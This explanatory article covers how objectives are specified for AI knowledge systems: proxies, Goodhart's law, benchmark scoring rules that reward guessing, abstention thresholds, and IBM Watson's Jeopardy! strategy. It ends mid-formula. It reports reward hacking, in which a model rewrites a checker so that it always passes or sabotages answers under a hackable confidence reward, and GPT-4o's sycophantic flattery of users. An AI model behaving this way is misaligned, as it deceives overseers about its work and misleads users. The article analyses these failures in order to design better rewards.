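# Specifying narrow and open-ended objectives for knowledge systems

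## What it means to give a knowledge system an objective

A knowledge system is an AI system that produces information, such as answers, reports, predictions or research proposals. In the early 1960s, a knowledge system called BASEBALL answered questions about a year of Major League games, and a decade later LUNAR answered questions about rocks from the Apollo missions. Most knowledge systems today are built on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, and people use them for anything from quiz questions to plans for laboratory work.

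A hospital might want a knowledge system to give its doctors a reliable account of what is known about a disease. That is the intended aim, but a training program cannot use it directly, so the builders have to supply a measure, such as the share of exam questions the system gets right or the average mark doctors give its reports. A system's objective is the measure that people train, select or instruct it to do well on. It is nearly always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the intended aim.

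A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. It is not necessarily an objective. For example, a hospital that runs two finished systems through the same 500 questions is only measuring them. But if a developer trains a system to do well on those questions, or releases whichever version scores highest on them, the benchmark has become an objective, and people should treat its scores with more suspicion.

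*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds a third level to what the designer wants and the proxy the designer specifies, namely what the system actually does. The first two can differ greatly, as they do in language models. The designer wants sensible answers, but the basic training objective is to predict the next word of a text. CSET still considers this objective a powerful, though far from perfect, proxy for giving sensible answers.

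Developers train systems on a score much simpler than what they want because, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) traces the habit to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks this suits puzzles and games but not recommending medical treatments, because the relevant preferences (the patient's, the family's, the insurer's, the taxpayer's) are unknown at the start of each case.

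### Three places where an objective enters

Training is the most obvious way to give a knowledge system an objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. The training objective is a weighted combination of these signals, so changing the signals or their weights changes the model.

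Developers then choose among the versions that training produces. OpenAI runs each candidate through test sets in mathematics, coding and chat, which it acknowledges are a proxy for usefulness. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions. Although choosing a version doesn't change the model itself, a developer who repeatedly keeps the high scorers will end up with systems that suit the selection score, whatever the training signal was.

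The last place an objective is given is the instruction in use, which consists of the user's request and the system prompt, a standing text from the developer that accompanies every conversation. An instruction is a proxy too. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) writes the user's full intent as *I* and the prompt as *P*, and treats *P* as a lossy projection of *I*. The system works from *P*, which leaves out whatever the user assumed, forgot to mention or had already ruled out. For example, a woman who asks for the best treatment for her father's tremor may not think to add that he lives alone and already forgets his pills.

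These objectives can conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the update's training had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

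Selection should have caught the sycophancy. The model generally did well on the test sets, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. When the fault became plain, the quickest remedy was to change the model's instructions. Staff rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the older model the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the problem, promised changes to both training techniques and system prompts.

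This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and its explanation of the cause is tentative. The account gives too little attention to the fact that the A/B test measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to training. A test that uses the same kind of data as training is a weak check on that training, because a model that has learned to win approval will win it again in the test.

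### Narrow and open-ended objectives

A narrow objective has a bounded task and an agreed way to check success. An open-ended objective leaves the method, the stopping point or the test of success largely unstated. Most real objectives fall between these two.

The distinction between narrow and open-ended objectives is older than machine learning. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) listed the requirements people had set for a "well structured" problem. The first was a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. Proving a theorem in formal logic comes close to meeting this requirement, but designing a house does not, because the architect starts without a definite test of a good design or a complete list of the materials and shapes worth considering. Simon nonetheless denied that there was a real boundary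 between well structured and ill structured problems. Even in chess, where a best move exists in principle, a program of his day had to maximise an approximate evaluation function, and a move could score well on that function and still lose the game. He concluded that problems as the world presents them are ill structured, and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

Five questions help to place an objective on this scale.

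1. Is there a way to check success?
2. How soon does the check give a result?
3. Who is able to carry it out?
4. How many methods does the objective allow?
5. When is the work finished?

The first two matter most for training. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable, he means that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds and can run on many solutions at once, its result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. A training run learns from each scored attempt, so quick and accurate scores mean more learning. As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. He also observes that benchmarks without these properties tend not to become popular, which weakens the evidence somewhat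 because hard-to-check tasks are mostly missing from the record.

A separate difficulty is that the person asking a question may be unable to check the answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, illustrated this in a talk with the question of whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risks outweigh the benefits, while another recommends it because it pays for itself within ten years. The person asking cannot tell which answer is better. The outcome takes years to see, and the reasoning is hard to evaluate without the expertise they lacked in the first place.

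An objective can be narrow by some of the five answers and open-ended by others. Stuhlmüller counts raising a company's revenue among the tasks where anyone can tell from the outcome whether the goal was met, and this is true for any given quarter. But the instruction "raise revenue" has no natural end and permits many methods, some of them illegal. Open-endedness is also different from difficulty, since a math problem that nearly everyone fails to solve may still have a single answer that a program can check instantly.

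### Four requests about Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease is a progressive brain disorder that impairs movement. Treatments ease its symptoms, but there is no cure yet. Suppose someone makes four requests to a knowledge system, each broader than the last.

| Request | Check on success | Time to a result | Who can check | Methods allowed | End of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a gene linked to Parkinson's disease | A match with a reference list | Seconds | Anyone with the list, or a program | Hardly matters | One correct name |
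| Summarise the evidence for a treatment | Firm for single facts, a matter of judgement for balance and omissions | Hours or days | A specialist who knows the trials | Several ways to search, select and weigh | When a reader judges the coverage sufficient |
| Propose a testable treatment | Reviewers for testability, a clinical trial for whether it works | Days for the review, years for the trial | Researchers, then trial teams and patients | Many | On delivery of the proposal, or on the trial's result |
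| Cure the disease | None until people agree on what counts as a cure | Years or decades | Patients, doctors and regulators over long follow-up | Almost any | Unstated |

Even the gene question required someone to decide what "linked" meant. It could mean a mutation that causes an inherited form of the disease or a common variant that slightly raises the risk, and the two lists would differ greatly in length. Wei gives a similar example, a request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players helps but many answers would still need looking up. The request is narrow because someone has settled the list of answers in advance, much as Simon would have expected.

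Wei remarks that verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and the same is true of a summary of medical evidence. Even a specialist who checks every statement will find only the false ones, and the summary's worst fault may be a trial that it leaves out. Readers may also need different summaries. A patient who fears side effects and a health service concerned about costs could each reasonably want a different emphasis from the same trials.

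The third request contains two easily confused objectives, a testable proposal and a treatment that works. A few researchers can judge within days whether a proposal is testable. The person asking cares about whether the treatment works, and finding that out takes a trial. Wei's example is a made-up diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate. This gap has long existed in human research. Stuhlmüller describes a funder who pays a university to find the best way to treat cancer, and researchers who work on related problems while also caring about papers, citations and looking impressive.

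The request for a cure leaves nearly everything unspecified. It could mean halting the disease, restoring lost movement or preventing new cases, in all patients or most of them, and it doesn't specify an acceptable cost or risk. Some researchers have tried to define such broad goals formally, and others would have the system act as an "oracle" that only answers questions about them, but someone still has to choose what to measure in both approaches.

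### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Most people now use "Goodhart's law" to mean the broader claim that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind illustrate the problem with school homework. A teacher rewards good marks because they usually go with learning, but a student can get good marks without learning by copying a friend's answers. If enough of the class does this, the teacher can no longer tell from the marks who understands the material, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The copying corresponds to what AI researchers call reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the intended aim.

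*Countdown-Code* (2026) builds a small test in which the difference is exact. A model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle and write its solution in one file, while a second file holds the program that checks the solution. The model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking program reports success and 0 otherwise, and the true reward depends on whether the puzzle has really been solved. Reward hacking is then any attempt for which

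$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0.$$

A model can score well by rewriting the checker so that it always reports success. This can happen without any wish to cheat, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. *Countdown-Code* finds that in ordinary mathematics training, where a program compares the final answer with a key the model cannot change, the proxy is so close to the true objective that no loophole remains.

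Few objectives are that simple. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that every non-trivial proxy can be exploited, though a given system may never find the exploit. The amount of optimisation also matters. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), which studies AI agents that research and write reports, warns that excessive optimisation against a learned reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer) can lower the quality that people see. Moderate optimisation against the same model may do no harm. Even the clicks behind the GPT‑4o episode carried some useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

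Goodhart's law applies to narrow objectives too. A system that has learned to reply "LRRK2", a well-known Parkinson's gene, whenever someone asks for a gene linked to the disease will get full marks on that question but may be unable to answer any other question about Parkinson's. A tester can detect this in a minute by asking for a second gene. The problem is much harder to detect in a system that has learned which treatment proposals please reviewers, because the trial that would show the proposals to be worthless is years away.

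## Scoring answers that can be checked

Even for a question as easy to check as the one about a Parkinson's gene, someone has to choose a scoring rule, the formula that sets how many points each kind of reply earns. This choice affects whether a knowledge system will reply "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer.

The most common scoring rule is accuracy, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a blank. If a system's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average, while abstaining, such as by replying "I don't know", scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero. A system that knows nothing about a four-option question still averages a quarter of a point by picking at random.

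Abstention only becomes worthwhile if wrong answers cost something. Suppose an examiner wants answers only when the chance of being right is above some confidence threshold $t$. The examiner can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstention and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

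In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two systems are each sure to answer 60 correctly. On each of the other 40, a guess has a 20% chance of being right. One system guesses on all 40 and, on average, gets 8 right and 32 wrong. The other abstains on all 40.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesser's score | Abstainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 60 |
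| 0.75 | 3 | −28 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −220 | 60 |

The guesser ranks first on accuracy even though nearly a third of its answers are false. The two systems would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were a quarter of a point. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, which is the chance that each guess is right.

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$, the abstainer gets 90 and the guesser gets 68. This version ranks systems in the same order as the penalty version because it is the same scale stretched and shifted. Human exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. IBM's Watson similarly had to choose whether to answer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a wrong answer costs money.

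### Why language models guess

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argues that hallucinations begin in the first stage of training and survive later stages because benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the argument further in the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

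In that first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. The text contains mistakes and the model picks some of them up, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if every sentence in the text were true. They compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, which ought to be easier. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone can use it as a judge by setting a cutoff and counting the statements above it as valid. If the model judges badly, it is giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones, and it will produce falsehoods at a corresponding rate. For a judging test that consists half of valid statements and half of random errors,

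$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of false statements}} \;-\; \delta.$$

For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often statements are true. Ordinary pretraining pushes models towards calibration, so $\delta$ is usually small.

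A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it cannot predict a stranger's birthday from them. To prove that such facts cause errors, Kalai and colleagues imagine drawing the birthdays missing from the training text at random after training. The model's guesses cannot depend on dates not yet drawn, so they can do no better than chance. The proof estimates how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of examples that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next example will be new.

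It follows that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The bound is approximate because it leaves out several corrections. One of them is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million, so the bound is much weaker for small collections. In the Parkinson's case, a pretrained model should rarely be wrong about LRRK2, which appears in thousands of papers, but it should be much more likely to err on a gene variant from a single case report, as it would on a stranger's birthday.

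The bound only covers calibrated models that have had no training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle move a language model closer to this behavior, and it does reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations largely on the tests that developers use to compare models.

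In a review of ten popular benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies from 1 to 10, but its marking guide may still put an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same pattern in four other well-known benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, also has errors in an estimated 6.5% of its questions. When the answer key is wrong, scoring by accuracy gives a point to a system that repeats the mistake and nothing to one that declines to answer.

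Two of OpenAI's own models show the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of it wrong. GPT‑5‑mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. Ravikumar cites an index that does penalise errors, taking off a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it, and the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

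The survey shows that the incentive exists, but it is weaker evidence that developers act on it. OpenAI released GPT‑5‑mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy alone does not decide which models reach users. Training may discourage abstention more directly than rankings do. Many developers train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, and this reward also gives no credit for declining to answer. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, where reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, though that average comes from only two pairs of models.

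Kalai and colleagues tested how an attempt to reduce hallucinations affects accuracy. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT‑5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the modified version, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

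They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a system has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty. If the penalty is stated, one system could in principle do best under all of them, by guessing freely when wrong answers lose no points and answering more cautiously when they lose 9. They want to add these instructions to existing benchmarks because special tests for hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

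### Scoring a stated confidence

A threshold only reveals whether a system's confidence is above or below $t$. An examiner can learn more by asking for an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which began as a way to mark weather forecasts, is the squared gap between $c$ and $y$. As a reward it becomes $-(c-y)^2$, and its average for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

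$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2.$$

The average score is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ of being right, so a system does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Its average score is then $-p(1-p)$. A system with a 70% chance of being right can therefore expect $-0.21$ at best.

But the system could get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If someone asks for a Parkinson's gene and it answers "banana" with zero confidence, then its confidence $c$ and correctness $y$ are both 0, and the reward is 0, the maximum. A bare Brier reward gives the same score to an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, as to one that is certain to be right, stated with full confidence.

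Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this. The expected reward at honest confidence becomes

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$. The system now does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and then stating its confidence honestly. At 70% it can expect 0.49, while "banana" still earns 0.

The point for correctness has to be large enough compared with the Brier term. If the trainer multiplies the Brier term by $k$, the expected reward is $p - kp(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, a system would gain by sabotaging every question on which its chance of being right is under 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and prove that the combined reward is safe only for $k$ up to 1. If the trainer uses a logarithmic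 penalty instead of the Brier term, the combined reward isn't safe at any weight.

Tan and colleagues then trained language models with several of these rewards on two mathematics datasets and HotpotQA, in which a model answers questions from source passages. They also made a version of HotpotQA with two passages missing at random, which made some questions much harder. Hackable rewards could lead to selective sabotage on these realistic datasets, while the non-hackable rewards resisted it. Damani and colleagues, who had earlier proposed adding the correctness point to the Brier score, had also tried hackable rewards but found no concrete evidence of the problem. Whether a model learns selective sabotage probably depends on the questions and the training run, but a trainer has little reason to use a hackable reward when a safe formula is just as simple.

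The safe rewards are closely related to the penalty rule. If a system states a confidence of 0.8, the examiner can score it as if it had taken the penalty exam at every threshold $t$, answering when $t$ was below 0.8 and abstaining when it was above. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scores from these exams gives a non-hackable reward. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the Brier reward with its extra point.

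Other weights are also safe but penalise confident mistakes by different amounts. For a wrong answer at 99% confidence, the Brier reward with its extra point gives about −0.98, while another safe reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, gives about −3.6. In the experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce relatively underconfident models. Choosing a confidence reward therefore still involves a judgement about how bad errors are.

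### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A scoring rule only supplies an incentive. To benefit from it, a system must estimate its own chance of being right reasonably well and act on that estimate. A simple test is to compare its score under the penalty rule with 0, the score for abstaining on every question. A negative score means that users whose stakes match the penalty would have been better off with no answers.

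The four commercial models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all scored below 0 at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried the same instructions on smaller open models. The main experiment gave 1,000 short trivia questions to 12 saved versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored below 0.

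Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". On the 500 questions used for this test, average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models were reacting to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the threshold it gave. An evaluator who reported only the rise from 20% to 91% could easily have declared the method a success.

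The models' individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right, it should give that answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.75 and above. One version of OLMo 3 broke this pattern on 40% of the questions, for instance by declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. The average across the 12 models was 13.5%. The stated threshold might have changed how confident the models were, but that would hardly make them more reliable.

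A model might fail because it doesn't know its own chance of being right, so Moon also supplied that chance. The model saw its earlier answer, the scoring rule, and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", then chose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3‑14B and Phi‑4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two judged their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points. Comparing two given numbers seems to be a different skill from applying that comparison to one's own knowledge.

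These were small models, and in three of the families Moon examined, the larger model did better on the supplied-probability test. The commercial models' response to the threshold also suggests that size or better training helps. But Moon cites a separate study in which GPT‑4o, a much larger model, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have tried almost every question it had some idea how to answer.

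### Training models to abstain

If instructions aren't enough, developers could train models to follow a threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with Qwen3‑14B. The first trains the model itself by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the penalty rule multiplied by $1-t$. The second leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters, to predict the probability that each answer is right. The system shows an answer only if that probability exceeds the threshold.

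They tested both on thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used, and repeated the training three times. They compared the selector with a filter that needs less computation. The filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true, then converts the response into a probability using 500 marked questions. On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the selector answered 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and its error rate among those answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. This is a real improvement because the selector answered more questions with a lower error rate, whereas a system can usually cut its errors just by answering less.

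The changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains. But each run used only 504 questions on a single machine, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a large laboratory could achieve. On 500 questions from another dataset, NQ‑Open, the selector beat the filter that uses less compute but still scored below a system that always abstains.

Moon had similar trouble in an experiment that trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Each example gave the model an answer to imitate if its estimated chance of being correct was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. At 0.5, the trained model answered 31% of questions. It should have answered more at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, but it answered only 17%. Abstention also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of questions, but adding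 "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 93%.

Training at four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it scored above 0 at two thresholds it had not seen, 0.4 and 0.6. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, mostly because its decisions didn't match the rule behind its training examples closely enough. The brevity line also undid its abstention. A different model, Qwen2.5‑7B, scored better than always abstaining at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen, after the two-threshold training. Moon trained each model only once, so these results show that training can help, but not that it does so reliably.

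Applying the threshold outside the model was more predictable. Moon asked each of the 12 versions whether its answer was true, converted the response into a probability using marked questions from the same set, and showed only the answers above the threshold. As intended, the systems answered fewer questions and were right more often as the threshold rose. They answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. But when Moon set up the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on another dataset, PopQA, the systems answered too many questions at 0.75 and scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

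The corrections that the selector and Moon's filter learned on one kind of question were unreliable on another. A hospital that buys a question-answering system should therefore not assume that confidence figures tuned on trivia will be reliable for questions about Parkinson's drugs.

### Who should set the threshold

The penalty is the number of right answers it would take to make up for one wrong answer. If that number is $L$, the confidence threshold for answering is $L/(1+L)$. The penalty depends on who is asking. A neurologist who will look up any gene the system names loses a minute to a wrong answer, and might accept a threshold of 0.3. A patient who is deciding whether to stop taking a drug might want 50 right answers to make up for each wrong one, which means a threshold of 0.98.

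Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical for a benchmark because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They propose that benchmarks openly state a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary or random one. This is reasonable for a test, which can use several thresholds and report them all. But a product has to behave in some way even when nobody states a threshold. OpenAI's written guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, which is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

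Sellers can also choose the threshold. CustomGPT.ai sells a system that answers questions from a customer's documents. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), three of its staff, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, compared it with products from OpenAI and Google. They took off 4 points for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 0.8, and for each answer to any of 18 questions that the documents didn't cover, even if the answer was right. Google's system had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but it answered nearly all of the uncovered questions, and OpenAI's system came first after the penalties. CustomGPT.ai's own product had the lowest accuracy and the lowest penalised score, so the company probably didn't choose the penalty to favour itself. Another seller might, which is a reason for buyers to ask how the ranking changes at other penalties. Here, OpenAI's system stayed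 first at every penalty from 1 to 9.

The people who know how much harm a wrong answer does in a given use should set the threshold. In a hospital, that means clinicians and patients more than the software's developer. They should also consider the harm of not answering. Every rule in this section gives abstention the same score on every question, but a patient who gets no answer about a dangerous drug combination may be worse off than one who gets a hedged answer. A single threshold for a whole system also treats a wrong dose and a wrong date of discovery as equally harmful.

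Typing the chosen number into a prompt won't do much with models like those Moon tested. Developers could train a separate model for each penalty, and Moon cites a study in which such models beat an external threshold when penalties were high. A hospital is more likely to be able to afford the external threshold, which needs marked answers to the kind of questions the hospital asks. When Moon tried this on OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse than always abstaining with 100 marked questions, slightly better with 200, and only a little better still with 2,540. A hospital's specialists could manage a few hundred questions, provided the answers can be marked right or wrong.

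## How a quiz show shaped IBM's Watson, and what changed in cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the best human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* It won partly because its engineers had built it not to answer when it was likely to be wrong. IBM later put the Watson name on products for cancer hospitals, where there was no answer key and withholding an answer was rarely useful.

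### What *Jeopardy!* rewards

Three players face a board of 30 clues in six categories, and then a second board with higher dollar values. The host reads a clue, and the first player to press a button, or "buzz in", gets to respond. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that a right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it. If the answer is wrong, the other players can respond. Answers are usually a name or a short phrase, and players earn nothing extra for an explanation or a source.

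A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns, so the threshold formula in the previous section gives a break-even confidence of 50% for buzzing.

Some clues also involve a bet. The boards hide three "Daily Doubles", and the player who finds one must stake money before responding. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, in which the players see only a category when they write down their bets, so they have to estimate their chance of being right before they see the clue.

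### How DeepQA answers a clue

Watson's question-answering software is called DeepQA. IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, but after four weeks of adaptation it got only 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The team tried for months to improve on this with published methods, then rebuilt nearly everything.

DeepQA first identifies the type of answer a clue requires. For example, a clue about a chess "maneuver" that speeds up the game requires the name of a move, castling. Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the type of answer in 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Hand-made tables of facts would have helped little with subjects this varied, so the team relied on general tools for analysing text. Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues just by looking up the answer in a database. The team did build special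 handling for puzzles such as rhymes. These make up only 2–3% of clues, but they usually fill a whole category, and missing all five can lose a game. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound.

DeepQA then searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles, literary works and other texts for possible answers. The contest ruled out live web searches. The search produces several hundred candidates. Most are wrong, but only the final response affects the score. If the search misses the right answer, no later step can recover it. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.

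A quick filter passes about 100 candidates on to slower evidence scoring. DeepQA searches again with each candidate added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rate what it finds. For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, the evidence includes a stored sentence about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A program that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compares grammatical structure rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a date check rules out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes.

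The last step combines the scores. DeepQA first merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A model trained on old clues with known answers then ranks the candidates and estimates the probability that the best one is right. The show accepts one response and deducts money for a mistake, so Watson needed a single answer and a reliable probability.

Watson had to do all this in about three seconds, the average time before players could buzz. An early version took two hours per clue on one processor. IBM cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

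Long before the televised match, the team also used *Jeopardy!* performance to decide which techniques to keep. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and judged techniques by their effect on the whole system's performance.

### Precision and the share of questions answered

The team's main measure was a curve that plotted precision against the share of questions attempted, at every confidence threshold. Precision is the percentage of attempted questions that a system gets right.

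Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of good confidence estimates with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of questions right if they answered all of them. One has perfect confidence estimates, so if it answers only the half with the highest confidence, 80% of its answers are right. The other has meaningless estimates, so 40% of its answers are right however few questions it attempts.

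| Player or system | Share answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, on its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, on every clue | 100% | 13% |
| Typical winners of past games | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during his 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

The human and machine figures are not directly comparable, because human winners could answer only the clues where they beat two opponents to the buzzer, while Watson's tests had no opponents. Jennings may well have known the answers to far more than 62% of the clues. The table does show that Watson had reached roughly the precision of ordinary winners, and that most of the work was in getting from PIQUANT's starting point to that level.

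### Buzzing, betting and Toronto

Watson's default confidence threshold for buzzing was close to 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, point out that this threshold maximises the expected score, whereas the aim is to win. Near the end of a game, the best threshold for winning can be very different. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its nearest opponent $13,500, with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy. The best threshold was zero, because a right answer would have put Watson out of reach and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than not buzzing. In another situation the team analysed, the best threshold jumped from 12% to 65% as Watson's score passed an opponent's.

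For Daily Doubles, Watson compared possible bets with the formula

$$E(b) = p\,V(S+b) + (1-p)\,V(S-b),$$

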